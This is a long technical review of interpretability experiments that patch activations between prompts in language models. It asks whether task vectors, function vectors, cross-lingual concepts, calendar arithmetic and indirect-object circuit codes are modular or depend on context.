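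A simple example shows how the layers can be modular when the heads are not. An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key from each earlier token, and attends where the two match. Suppose the state at the last token contains a vector for "which city?". One head might turn this vector into a query that matches only the key of "Cusco", and another head into a query that matches only the key of "Valencia". When the vector is copied into a story set in Cusco, the first head retrieves the name, and when it is copied into a story set in Valencia, the second head does. Both patches give the hybrid answer, but neither head retrieves the city in every story. The same vector therefore has a constant effect on the heads taken together, while its effect on any one head depends on the story.

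Patching whole layers cannot distinguish a general rule from a set of specialised heads if every city in the test has its own head, and this test had at most five cities because each story element came from a list of three to five values. Having so few cities also weakens the finding about heads, since a head that acts for Valencia but not for four other cities could be responding to Spanish places in general.

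Individual heads can be far more general than this. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, 2025) studied prompts in which Llama-70B reads a list and then picks out an item of a given kind, such as a fruit. They replaced only the queries of 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, with queries from a prompt that had a different list and asked for a different kind of item. In 86% of cases, the model then chose the item in its own list that met the other prompt's request. Replacing the queries of 79 randomly chosen heads had no such effect. Patching the original 79 heads still worked 80% of the time when nothing in the other prompt's list matched its request, so the queries can't have been carrying an item already chosen from that list.

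How well this code transfers depends on the kind of request and on where the question appears. Sen Sharma and colleagues had identified the 79 heads with requests for kinds of objects. The same heads transferred requests for people of a given profession almost as well (84%), requests for a nationality about half the time, and requests for a rhyme only 4% of the time. Transfer also fell nearly to zero when the question came before the list. Further patches indicated that, with this order, the model checks each item as it reads it and marks the ones that match, so by the end it only has to find the mark. Variengien and Winsor did transfer questions placed before a story, but they replaced the whole state at the last token rather than just the queries of certain heads, so the two results don't directly conflict.

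### A narrow range of requests

The 98 successes cover many models but few requests. The main story datasets contain requests for the character's name, the character's job and the city, each worded in three ways. GPT-4 wrote the 100 stories to fit templates. The donor and recipient prompts always came from the same dataset, so nobody tested whether a request from a story would work in a translation or a piece of code.

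The experiment requires every request to make sense in every context, which excludes some of the hardest cases. For instance, Variengien and Winsor could not use an existing dataset of facts because one can ask for the capital of a country but not of a person. A model might well represent "capital" differently depending on the kind of thing it is asked about, and an experiment with this rule would not detect this.

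All the requests also concern a single attribute. A reader of Variengien's post asked about posing the question "Where does character Alice come from?" after a story in which several characters from different countries live in the same city. The model would have to represent both the person and the attribute, and its representation of one could depend on the other. Variengien guessed that the results would carry over and that one might even see the model build the request in steps. The paper leaves requests with several attributes to future work.

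The same reader asked whether the states for one request look alike across stories. Variengien had not examined the vectors, reasoning that it is hard to tell from them alone which differences affect the model's output. This is a fair reason to start with patching, but the size of the interaction term remains unknown. It could be large, since the later layers only had to distinguish three requests.

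The reader also doubted that the request and the story are separate, because distractors in the story could spoil the request and make models name the wrong city. Patching in a clean request had largely repaired the answers. Variengien replied that such a distractor works because the model treats it as a request. When the context repeats "The next story is in Paris", the model probably looks for the word that followed this phrase, and a clean request overwrites that instruction.

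On this view, the whole prompt influences which request the model forms, but once formed, the request works in any context, which would be enough for a modular code. Variengien and Winsor found one result that fits this view badly when they patched in the opposite direction, from prompts with a distractor into a clean prompt. In Pythia-12b, this changed the clean prompt's answer 81.5% of the time if the distractor had named a wrong city, but only 29% of the time if it had named the right one. If the patched state were just an instruction to repeat the word after a certain phrase, it should have had the same effect in both cases. Its effect apparently depended on whether the distractor agreed with the story. In the smaller Pythia-410m, the two rates were nearly equal, at 76% and 72%. Variengien and Winsor leave open whether the larger model used a different mechanism when the two cities agreed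 or whether their method failed.

### Task vectors and function vectors

A request such as "which city?" is explicit in the prompt. Language models can also infer what to do from examples, an ability called in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may answer "Yellow". In 2023, two groups tried to move the inferred task from one prompt to another.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, patched the residual stream, much as in request-patching. Their donor prompt gave examples of a task and ended with an unrelated word, such as "Plum →". They saved the state at the last arrow in a middle layer and wrote it into a prompt that contained only "Corn →". If the model answers "Yellow", the state must carry something like "give the colour", not just the colour of a plum. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the patched models kept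 about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. Without the patch they reached only 10–20%.

In this experiment the recipient has no task of its own, so the patched state meets no competition. Hendel and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with three pairs of tasks, in which the recipient contained examples of a different task. The hybrid answer applies the donor's task to the recipient's last word:

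| Task in the recipient's examples | Task in the patched state | Ordinary accuracy on the recipient's task | Hybrid answers after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The patched state clearly outweighed the examples. But the tasks were simple, with one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, a successful patch might give the recipient something like an averaged example rather than an abstract rule.

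Variengien's post describes an experiment that separates requests from tasks. After further examples of the same sort, the donor prompt ends with "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:", which continues with K, and the recipient ends with "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:", which continues with E. Moving the donor's state at the last colon into the recipient changed the model's answer from E to 3, which follows B in the recipient. If the state had contained only the rule "repeat what followed this letter before", the answer would still have been E. The state therefore contained the particular letter to look up, B, as well as or instead of the general rule.

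Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, took a different approach and built a vector from the outputs of selected heads. To choose them, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that these no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average over intact prompts, and measured the head's effect as

effect = P(correct answer after the replacement) − P(correct answer before it)

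The function vector for a given task is the sum of the average outputs, on that task, of the attention heads with the highest average effect. Adding this vector to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task.

Averaging tests something different from copying a single state. In the notation used above, the activation for task t in context c is m + a_t + b_c + g_tc. Averaging over all contexts cancels the last two terms and leaves m + a_t. If a function vector works, it therefore shows that the constant part of the task's code is sufficient in the new prompt. If it fails, averaging may have removed an interaction term that the model needs. However, averaging only cancels the effects of features of the context that vary. If every prompt in the average is in English and has the same layout, the effects of English and that layout stay in the vector.

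### How well the vectors replicate

The original studies covered a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 11 tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation. It compared the accuracy achieved with each vector to the model's ordinary accuracy when it sees five examples. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which the vector, at its best layer, recovered a given fraction of that ordinary accuracy.

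| Method | Half | 75% | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are somewhat high, because Da Silva and colleagues picked the best settings for each combination and, for function vectors, had only 50 test words per task. Even so, in about a quarter of combinations no function vector reached half of the ordinary accuracy. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and translation out of English went badly in many models.

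The failures are hard to interpret as evidence about codes. Many of them came from the choice of settings, since changing the number of heads and the strength of the vector raised the share at the 90% level from 20% to 52%. Todd and colleagues had found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J. In Mistral-7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until Da Silva and colleagues included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. They take this as evidence against the assumption that a few heads carry the task. But a reusable code could be spread across many heads, so the result is not evidence against modularity.

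Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, asked more directly whether a vector depends on the wording of the prompts it came from. The study has 12 tasks with eight templates each, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. That makes 4,032 ordered pairs of templates. Where vectors worked at all, a change of template usually cost little. These are results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

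| Task | Same template | Different template |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Antonym | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Capital of a country | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |

Moving vectors between prompt styles, for example from a question to something like program code, was no harder than moving them within one style. Nadaf concludes that the vectors capture an abstract instruction that does not depend on style. The design supports a weaker conclusion, because every template names its task. A recipient prompt like "What is the antonym of hot?" already contains the instruction that the vector is supposed to add, so no hybrid answer differs from the recipient's correct answer. A vector could therefore succeed by strengthening a request that the model had already formed from the prompt.

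Nadaf also patched the residual stream between runs with vectors from matching and non-matching templates, and measured how much accuracy this recovered. Patching fully recovered accuracy on plurals, past tenses, antonyms and first letters at some layer in four or five of the six models. It recovered none at any layer in five of the six models when the task was to spell a word backwards or reverse the sentiment of a phrase. A model that can't do a task may have no code for it to move, so these failures don't show that the codes for the two tasks are entangled. The vectors for backward spelling scored between 3% and 39% even in their own templates, and across tasks, vectors did best where the model could already do the task without help.

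Function vectors transfer less well across larger changes of format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven tasks from English prompts, from prompts in French or Spanish, and from multiple-choice questions. They added the vectors to prompts that begin with three pairs of antonyms, continue with two translations into French, and end with a new word. When the new word is "salty" and no vector is added, Llama-3.1-70B tends to favour the French translation. The antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which starts answers in that format.

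Opiełka and colleagues got more consistent results from a different set of heads, which they selected for producing similar outputs for the same task in all three formats. The antonym vectors from these heads favoured "sweet" whichever format they came from. The top five heads of this kind did not overlap with the top five for function vectors in any of the four models they studied. These more abstract vectors were weaker and had almost no effect in prompts without examples. They could strengthen a task that the prompt already suggested but could not introduce one.

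Opiełka and colleagues also report that function vectors for the same task are nearly at right angles when they come from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. A separate code for each format could produce this result, but so could a modular code. Within a format, the vectors in Llama-3.1-70B had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), so most of each vector evidently reflects the format. Suppose that the format accounts for 90% of a vector's squared length and the task for 10%, and that the parts for different formats and tasks are all at right angles. Two tasks in the same format then have a similarity of 0.9, while the same task in two formats has a similarity of only 0.1, even if the task part is identical in both. To distinguish the two explanations, one could subtract the vector for another task in the same format, as in the difference patch,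 and test whether the remainder works in the other formats.

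## Moving concepts and operations across languages and tasks

In most of the experiments with requests and tasks, the donor and recipient were the same kind of text in the same language. Patching between different languages or kinds of text is a harder test. If a model has one code for the concept of a book, a state computed from the German word should work when patched into a prompt that translates from French. If it has one procedure for addition, a state from "6+8=" should work when patched into a question about months.

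### Concepts and output languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, studied word translation in Llama 2 7B. Each prompt contains five example translations from one language into another, followed by a new word to translate. In their main example, the donor prompt ends with the German word for "book", to be translated into Italian, and the recipient prompt ends with the French word for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese. For 200 such pairs, they replaced the recipient's residual stream at the last token with the donor's, one layer at a time.

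| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12 to 16 | "Limone", Italian for "lemon" | The output language |
| 17 to 31 | "Libro", Italian for "book" | The language and the concept |

"Limone" is a hybrid answer that combines the donor's output language with the recipient's concept. Dumas and colleagues also tried donors with the same layout but random words and languages, so that there was no task to infer. These donors did no harm in layers 0 to 11 either, which suggests that the last token doesn't contain anything about the translation at that stage. The lack of any change in the early layers therefore doesn't mean that the code failed to transfer.

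The other hybrid answer, "book" in Chinese, never appeared, because the last token already represents the output language by the time the concept reaches it. To obtain this answer, Dumas and colleagues patched the word to be translated instead of the end of the prompt, replacing the state at that word's last token in a given layer and all later ones. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability, as long as the patch started no later than layer 15.

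One can therefore swap the concept and the output language separately, but this doesn't show that "book" has the same code in German and French. The model might represent a German concept and then apply a German-to-Chinese translation to it, or keep parallel copies of each concept. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging the states from five prompts that named the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each language had its own code, the average should be a blend that no language-specific translation could use. The averaged state instead made the correct answer more likely than a single German donor did. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit did not come merely from smoothing out differences between examples. The gain from averaging across languages also appeared in five other models, including Llama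 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

The answer had to be in Chinese, and one of the five averaged prompts contained the Chinese word. That prompt may account for some of the gain, although the German donor had already worked without it. Averaging also weakens the interaction between concept and language, as it does for function vectors. The result shows that what the languages share is enough for translation, but each language could still add something of its own.

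The shared part also works outside translation. When Dumas and colleagues moved averaged states into definition prompts, the model's definitions were about as close to dictionary entries as those it produced when given the word itself. All these concepts were things one can draw, such as a book or a lemon. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts tied to one language, such as their example of the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

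### Grammar in up to fifteen languages

Grammar is a harder test of whether languages share a code, because languages differ more in how they mark number or gender than in whether they have a word for "book". Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". For each language, they trained a direction in the residual stream so that swapping the components of the two sentences' activations along it would switch the verb. They then used the direction learned from one language, such as English, to make the swap between two sentences in another, such as Italian. They did the same for the gender of pronouns and for questions with a displaced object ("I know what she saw"), in four models with 1 to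 3.4 billion parameters.

The researchers scored each exchange by how much the probability of the donor's word rose relative to how much the recipient's fell, so the study does not report a transfer rate. Directions from other languages had significantly larger effects than two controls. One control used directions learned for a different construction, and the other replaced the verbs with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". The sentences were close translations of each other, so a direction might have encoded the pair "is" and "are" rather than singular and plural. But the directions for number also worked with words that were not in the training sentences, which is evidence against this.

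Boguraev and colleagues tested nine sentence positions, and at all of them transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax. A direction completely independent of language would have transferred equally well between all languages, so the representations seem to be only partly shared.

The experiment also doesn't show that the languages encode number the same way along the shared direction. Each exchange was between two sentences in the same language, and only the direction came from another language. Suppose plurals lie at the positive end of the direction in English and the negative end in Italian. Exchanging two Italian sentences' components along the English direction would still switch the Italian verb. Ruling this out would require copying the component from an English sentence into an Italian one.

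### Programs in a language left out

Researchers can score transfer more strictly with programming languages, because they can run the patched model's output. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, used prompts that describe a function, name a programming language and end with the same formatting instructions. They edited only the information that later tokens can get from these final instructions, and they blocked the model from attending to the part of the description that the edit was meant to change. The recipient's own request therefore competed with the edit much less than in the experiments with stories.

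Suppose the recipient prompt asks for a Java function that adds up a number's digits, and the edit should make the model multiply them instead. Christensen and colleagues subtracted the average state for the sum from the average state for the product in each of the other languages. They then averaged these differences and added the result to the Java prompt's state. This is the difference patch described earlier, averaged over many contexts, excluding the recipient's. They counted a program as correct if it passed six tests.

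The study used four functions and ten languages. In two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7 13B, edits built from other languages generally recovered most of the effect of edits built from the recipient prompt's own language. Adding one edit for the function and another for the language to a prompt that specified neither also worked. Adding a third, for iteration or recursion, worked much less well. The edits did not transfer in Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on code.

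Another experiment copied whole states instead of differences. The donor prompt showed a program in one language, for instance one that subtracts a number's smallest digit from its largest. The recipient prompt had no program, and the researchers named a different language only after they had copied the state. The hybrid answer is then the donor's algorithm written in the new language. With four algorithms and 90 ordered pairs of languages, there were 360 possible transfers per model:

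| Model | Transfers tested | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 (93%) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 (95%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 (98%) |
| RWKV-7 13B | 307 | 307 (100%) |

Without the donor's state, or with random noise in its place, no program was correct. The researchers tested a transfer only if the model could write the program in the new language in an ordinary run, and the first three models had to do so without looking back at the example. Qwen met this condition in fewer than half of cases. The percentages therefore measure how well a state transfers once it contains the algorithm, not how often the model forms such a state.

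Averaging the donors had a different effect here than in the translation experiment. It worked in 76 of 80 cases for the two more ordinary algorithms. The other two add one to each digit before summing, and for them the average nearly always failed on Gemma-4-31B. For one of these, single donors had succeeded in 42 of 50 cases, but with the average state the model wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages. If the representation of "add one" were the same vector in every language, averaging would have preserved it. So either the representation depends partly on the language, or later layers use it only when the rest of a real donor's state is present.

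Christensen and colleagues saw a clearer sign of interaction when they built an edit from a single language. They prompted Gemma to write Java and added an edit for "iteration" taken from Haskell, which has no ordinary loops. The model wrote valid Java in a style closer to Haskell, using a stream reduction where it would normally have used a loop. To account for this, they added a term to their formula that depends on both the strategy and the language, which is an interaction term in the sense used here.

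Transfer was also lower when the function, the language and the wording were all new. In this test, the edit represented a modification such as "square the result", learned from other functions and applied to a new one, such as a product of digits. It produced a correct program in 111 of 160 cases in RWKV-7 (69%), 88 in Qwen (55%), 71 in the smaller Gemma (44%) and 48 in the larger one (30%). Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never produced a correct program.

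In the main experiments, donors and recipients described each function in the same words. The edits worked less often with paraphrases but still mostly succeeded. On Mistral-Small-3.2, they largely failed even with identical wording. Christensen and colleagues note that this model may store the information at other token positions, in which case the failure is weak evidence about whether its codes are entangled.

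### Months, weekdays and hours

Language models often represent the months as points on a circle, and do the same with weekdays. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converting 14 to February. A model could instead move six steps round the circle.

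Most of the evidence comes from patches between tasks. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate small set of directions that carry the result for each of four tasks (months, weekdays, hours and plain addition). They then copied the activation's components along these directions from one task into another, although they had not trained the directions for such transfers. Copying from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce "February", the 14th month counting from January. Across the three cyclic tasks, these patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. On the months task, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

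In the other direction, copying activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce "14". The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high (such as 114), and it never answered with a month.

The patches into addition also show that the model computes the sum before wrapping it around the calendar. Three and fifteen both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve, but patches from the two kinds of prompt gave different numbers. For questions like "twenty months after October" that the model had answered incorrectly, the patched addition prompt still gave the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had trouble converting the sum to a month.

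Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. They chose neurons whose output weights point strongly into the directions that carry the result. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. By the same criterion, 16 neurons mattered for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of them were among the 28.

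Each of these neurons responds to the sum periodically. Some distinguish odd sums from even ones, others have a period of 10 and so depend on the sum's last digit, and the rest have periods of 5, 20, 50 or 100. None has a period of 7, 12 or 24, the periods one would expect if the model had a separate mechanism for each cycle. This is strong evidence for a modular code for the sum, but only in one model and for addition questions. Feucht and colleagues did not study questions that count backwards or ask for the distance between two dates.

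### Few shared neurons

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, seem to have found the opposite. For each of seven cyclic tasks, including months, weekdays, musical notes and the columns of a chessboard, they searched one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a small set of neurons that could keep the task working when they set the layer's other neurons to zero. The sets had little in common, with a median overlap between two tasks of 0.122 (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set). The same calculation on the neuron counts from Llama gives an overlap with plain addition of 0.57 for months, 0.54 for weekdays and 0.86 for hours.

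Desai and Pendharkar then tested whether activations could move between tasks despite this. While the model worked on one task, they zeroed the neurons selected for another, then patched in those neurons' activations from a run on that other task. They scored the repair like recovered logit difference, from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair), using the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer.

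Donors that moved the same number of steps in the same direction as the recipient scored 0.651 higher than donors that moved a different number of steps or in the opposite direction (95% interval 0.474 to 0.838, over 42 ordered pairs of tasks). In a matching pair, for example, the donor moved two months forward and the recipient moved two weekdays forward.

Matched donors beat donors with the wrong shift by a large margin, 0.651, but mostly because the wrong-shift donors did so badly. Matched donors beat the average of three controls by only 0.252. These controls were the donor with the wrong shift, a donor that made the right shift from the opposite side of the cycle, and a patch of randomly chosen neurons. If all these averages cover the same comparisons, matched donors beat the last two controls by only about 0.05 on average, since (0.651 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 is about 0.25. The result supports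 the idea that the activations carry the shift in a form that other tasks can use, but it doesn't establish whether the selected neurons carry it any better than others.

The two studies do not clearly conflict, because "shared neurons" means something different in each. Feucht and colleagues counted every neuron that writes strongly to the result, while Desai and Pendharkar looked for one small set of neurons sufficient for each task. If many neurons have similar effects, two searches can pick different ones even when the tasks use the same mechanism. The scoring in the Qwen study is another reason to doubt that the studies conflict. It excluded examples where zeroing one task's neurons barely affected the other task, so those neurons affected both tasks in every example that counted.

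The models and questions also differed. Qwen's questions involved moving only one or two steps, which might not require addition, whereas Llama's involved offsets of up to two full cycles. Desai and Pendharkar also tested Llama-3.1-8B, but only ten comparisons met their criteria, too few to settle the matter.

Both studies suggest that knowing a model represents months in a circle is not enough to tell how it calculates with them. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition at layer 18. In Qwen, all seven tasks had circular codes, but patching in activations with the wrong shift still failed to correct the answer.

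### Inferring the gap between two dates

These questions state how far to move, but in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model work out the distance. In a typical prompt, a conference is scheduled between January 13 and March 13, the same length of time as between May 13 and a date whose month the model must supply (July). They ran Llama-3.1-8B on every combination of the three given months, A, B and C, and split the activation at the last token into averages and interaction terms, as in the formula for a(v, c) but with three variables.

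In the middle layers, the interaction term for A and B mainly encoded the gap between them, B − A. The gap depends on both months, so the separate contributions of A and B can't contain it, and any model that represents it must have an interaction term. An interaction term is therefore not always a sign of entanglement. The code for the gap is modular if it stays the same when something else changes, such as the third month or the kind of thing the question is about.

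Arora and colleagues tested this by moving the interaction term between domains. They removed it from prompts about months and inserted the corresponding term from prompts about hours, such as "between 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock" for January and March. Removing the term at around layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy, and inserting the term from hours restored it. They could also shift the answer by a chosen number of months, using the difference between the vector for one gap, taken from hours, and the vector for another gap, taken from months. In other models and domains, the transplanted term generally recovered part of the lost accuracy. The result sometimes depended on the direction of the transfer. In the Llama models, moving the term from months to hours left accuracy below normal, while the reverse move raised it above normal.

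From layer 18 onward, the model instead relied on the interaction of all three months, which encodes the answer. This interaction term transferred much less consistently. It worked between months and hours in the Llama models, as expected if both use the same addition, but had little effect in most other combinations of model and domain. Arora and colleagues note that the change occurs at the same layer as the 28 addition neurons, though their own study did not examine neurons.

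### Codes that match after a rotation

The three-way term transferred much better after Arora and colleagues rotated the vectors from one domain to align with those from the other. A code that transfers this way has the same internal arrangement in both domains but a different orientation in each.

Let d be the step between two values in the donor's context, and let Q be a rotation that turns every such step into the corresponding step in the recipient's context. An ordinary difference patch adds d where it should add Qd. If Q turns the step by an angle θ, the error has length 2 sin(θ/2) times the length of d, so at 60 degrees it is already as long as the step itself. Rotating the difference first removes the error:

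h(r₂, c₂) + Q[h(r₁, c₁) − h(r₂, c₁)] = h(r₁, c₂)

A code that rotates with the context lies between modular and fully entangled. It is not modular as defined here, because its form changes with the context and its interaction term is not zero, but one rule describes the change for every value. Once we know how enough of the colours move between circles and squares, we can use the rotation to predict where the others go. If each coloured shape had a separate, unrelated code, knowing about red and green would not help us predict the code for blue. Smolensky's tensor products also lie in between, because they change an item's code by a fixed rule when its role changes.

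The network still has to read the code in each context. The researchers calculate the rotation Q and apply it themselves, so a successful transfer doesn't show that the network performs this rotation. Its later layers might adjust to the context, or separate components might each read one version of the code. Someone using a probe might be able to realign it with a modest number of examples from a new context.

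A rotation can also match unrelated codes. In the code with nine directions, the three coloured circles are at right angles to one another, and so are the three coloured squares. A rotation can therefore map each circle exactly onto the square of the same colour, but a rotation could equally well map red circles onto green squares. The rotation is informative only if it also works for values that the researcher left out when fitting it.

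Arora and colleagues fitted the rotation on 70% of their prompt variants and tested it on the rest, but every combination of months had already appeared in the fitting data. The variants differed only in details such as the name of the person addressed and the day of the month. They also allowed the rotation eleven dimensions, which is enough to match twelve equally spaced points to any other twelve with the same spacing, in any order. Real codes are not spaced so evenly, but the improvement is still only weak evidence that months and hours share a structure.

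Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, tested transfer between contexts on held-out concepts. Their models read several descriptions paired with words and then had to name the thing in a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for "moon". The materials covered 1,854 concrete objects, and each context was a different set of example pairs. Xu and colleagues identified a subspace of the middle and late layers for each context and used some of the concepts to learn a rotation between two of these subspaces. They then took the vector from one held-out concept to another in one context, rotated it, and added it in the other context. If the transfer succeeds, the model should favour the new concept's word over the old one's.

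Xu and colleagues conclude that the relations between concepts persist across contexts and that the model uses them to reach its answers. In Llama-3.1 70B, the arrangement of concepts became more similar across contexts as the number of examples rose to 24, and changed little after that. However, the contexts differed only in their examples. Because the task was always the same, the hybrid answer is just the donor's word, and the test covers a much narrower range than moving between languages or from addition to months.

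Context can also determine what a state refers to. In *Context Is King* (2026), a patched entity's state carries its identity at some layers and its place in the order given by the context at others. Suppose a donor prompt mentions Ann and then Bob, a recipient prompt mentions Carol and then Dave, and a researcher copies the state for Bob into the recipient. The model should continue the recipient prompt as if it were about Bob if the state encodes identity, but as if it were about Dave if the state encodes "the second person". The code for "second" could be modular, working with any list of names, even though the person it picks out depends on the context.

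## Swapping attention heads and comparing circuits

A code for someone's place in a list also appears in one of the best-studied circuits in a language model. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one with 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model uses it for the task from Zhang and Nanda's experiment, in which a sentence like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave some milk to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers who know what each head does can patch a single step of the computation and predict the model's answer.

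### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven classes, which *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) summarises:

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and so detect the repetition |
| Previous-token heads | Copy the first "John" to the position after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
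| Subject-inhibition heads | Read the result at the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name movers | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Also attend to the names, but lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Take over if a researcher disables the name movers |

The subject-inhibition heads send two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, John. The position signal records whether that name came first or second in the opening clause, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes it as the dominant signal.

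Wang and colleagues fitted a formula for how far the indirect object leads the subject in logits. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it as a model of the task:

lead = 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × token signal

Each signal counts as +1 when it fits the sentence and −1 when a patch has reversed it. Without a patch, the lead is 3.30. Reversing the token signal lowers it to 1.32, so the answer is still "Mary". Reversing the position signal lowers it to −1.32, and the answer becomes "John". The formula has no term for the combination of the two signals, so reversing the position signal changes the lead by the same amount whatever the token signal is. This is evidence for a modular position code within sentences of this type.

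### Two swap rates in one circuit

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tested two steps of this circuit with patches, though the study was mainly meant to shrink circuits by further training. The method treats GPT-2 as a graph with 2,041 connections between components. Each round cuts the least important connections by feeding them activations from a corrupted prompt, then trains a small addition to the weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's outputs. A cut is kept only if accuracy and general language ability stay within set limits.

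The condensed circuit for the indirect-object task had 58 connections and 24 heads. Of those heads, 17 were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had named. A search without training needed 61 heads to reach the same accuracy, and 36 of these had no known role.

Senthil Kumar then swapped activations between prompts with different correct answers, using 200 pairs in each of three runs, and counted how often the model gave the answer that Wang and colleagues' account predicts:

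| Swapped heads | Unmodified GPT-2 | Circuit found without training | Condensed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Subject-inhibition heads | 64.5% | 73.5% | 93.0% |
| Random heads, as a control for subject inhibition | 1% | 4% | 3% |

The name movers' nearly perfect rate is weak evidence about how the model represents information, because their output already contains the chosen name and the swap just copies it. The subject-inhibition heads act before the model chooses a name, so their lower rate is more informative.

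Their code may fail in some sentences, but the other columns suggest that much of the gap between 64.5% and 100% arises because the same information reaches the name movers by other routes. The circuit found without training has the same weights as the unmodified model and differs only in that connections outside it carry corrupted activations. This change alone raised the rate to 73.5%. When Senthil Kumar cut the untrained circuit down to the size of the condensed one, it stopped working in two of the three runs. In the third, it still did the task with 88.5% accuracy, and the swap succeeded 84.5% of the time. The corrupted activations come from prompts with a different answer, so they may have helped produce some of these answers, but the control with random heads shows that they rarely did so alone.

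A transfer rate therefore depends on which variable a researcher patches, where they patch it, and which routes around it stay open. The circuit as a whole has no single rate, so 64.5% doesn't mean GPT-2 is about two-thirds modular. The 93.0% also comes from a retrained network. Its outputs on this task stay close to the original's, but the training constrained only outputs, and the condensed circuit leaves out 9 of the 26 named heads.

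A stricter version of the swap would also change the names. Suppose the donor is "When Anna and Tom went shopping, Anna gave some milk to", where the repeated name comes first. Moving its position signal into the sentence about Mary and John should steer the name movers away from the first name and produce the hybrid answer, "John". If both prompts contain the same two names, the predicted answer is the same as the donor's.

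Senthil Kumar also removed pairs of connections from 48 condensed circuits, taken from several models and tasks. In every circuit, removing at least one pair had a different effect from the sum of removing each connection alone. This interaction between connections differs from the interaction term of a representation. Two connections in series will interact even if the code passing through them is perfectly modular, because removing either one already breaks the chain.

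### Seventy-five circuits for copying and one shared core

Researchers often look for modularity by comparing circuits. If a model uses different connections for two kinds of input, it seems to have a separate mechanism for each. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task the same and varying how common the words were.

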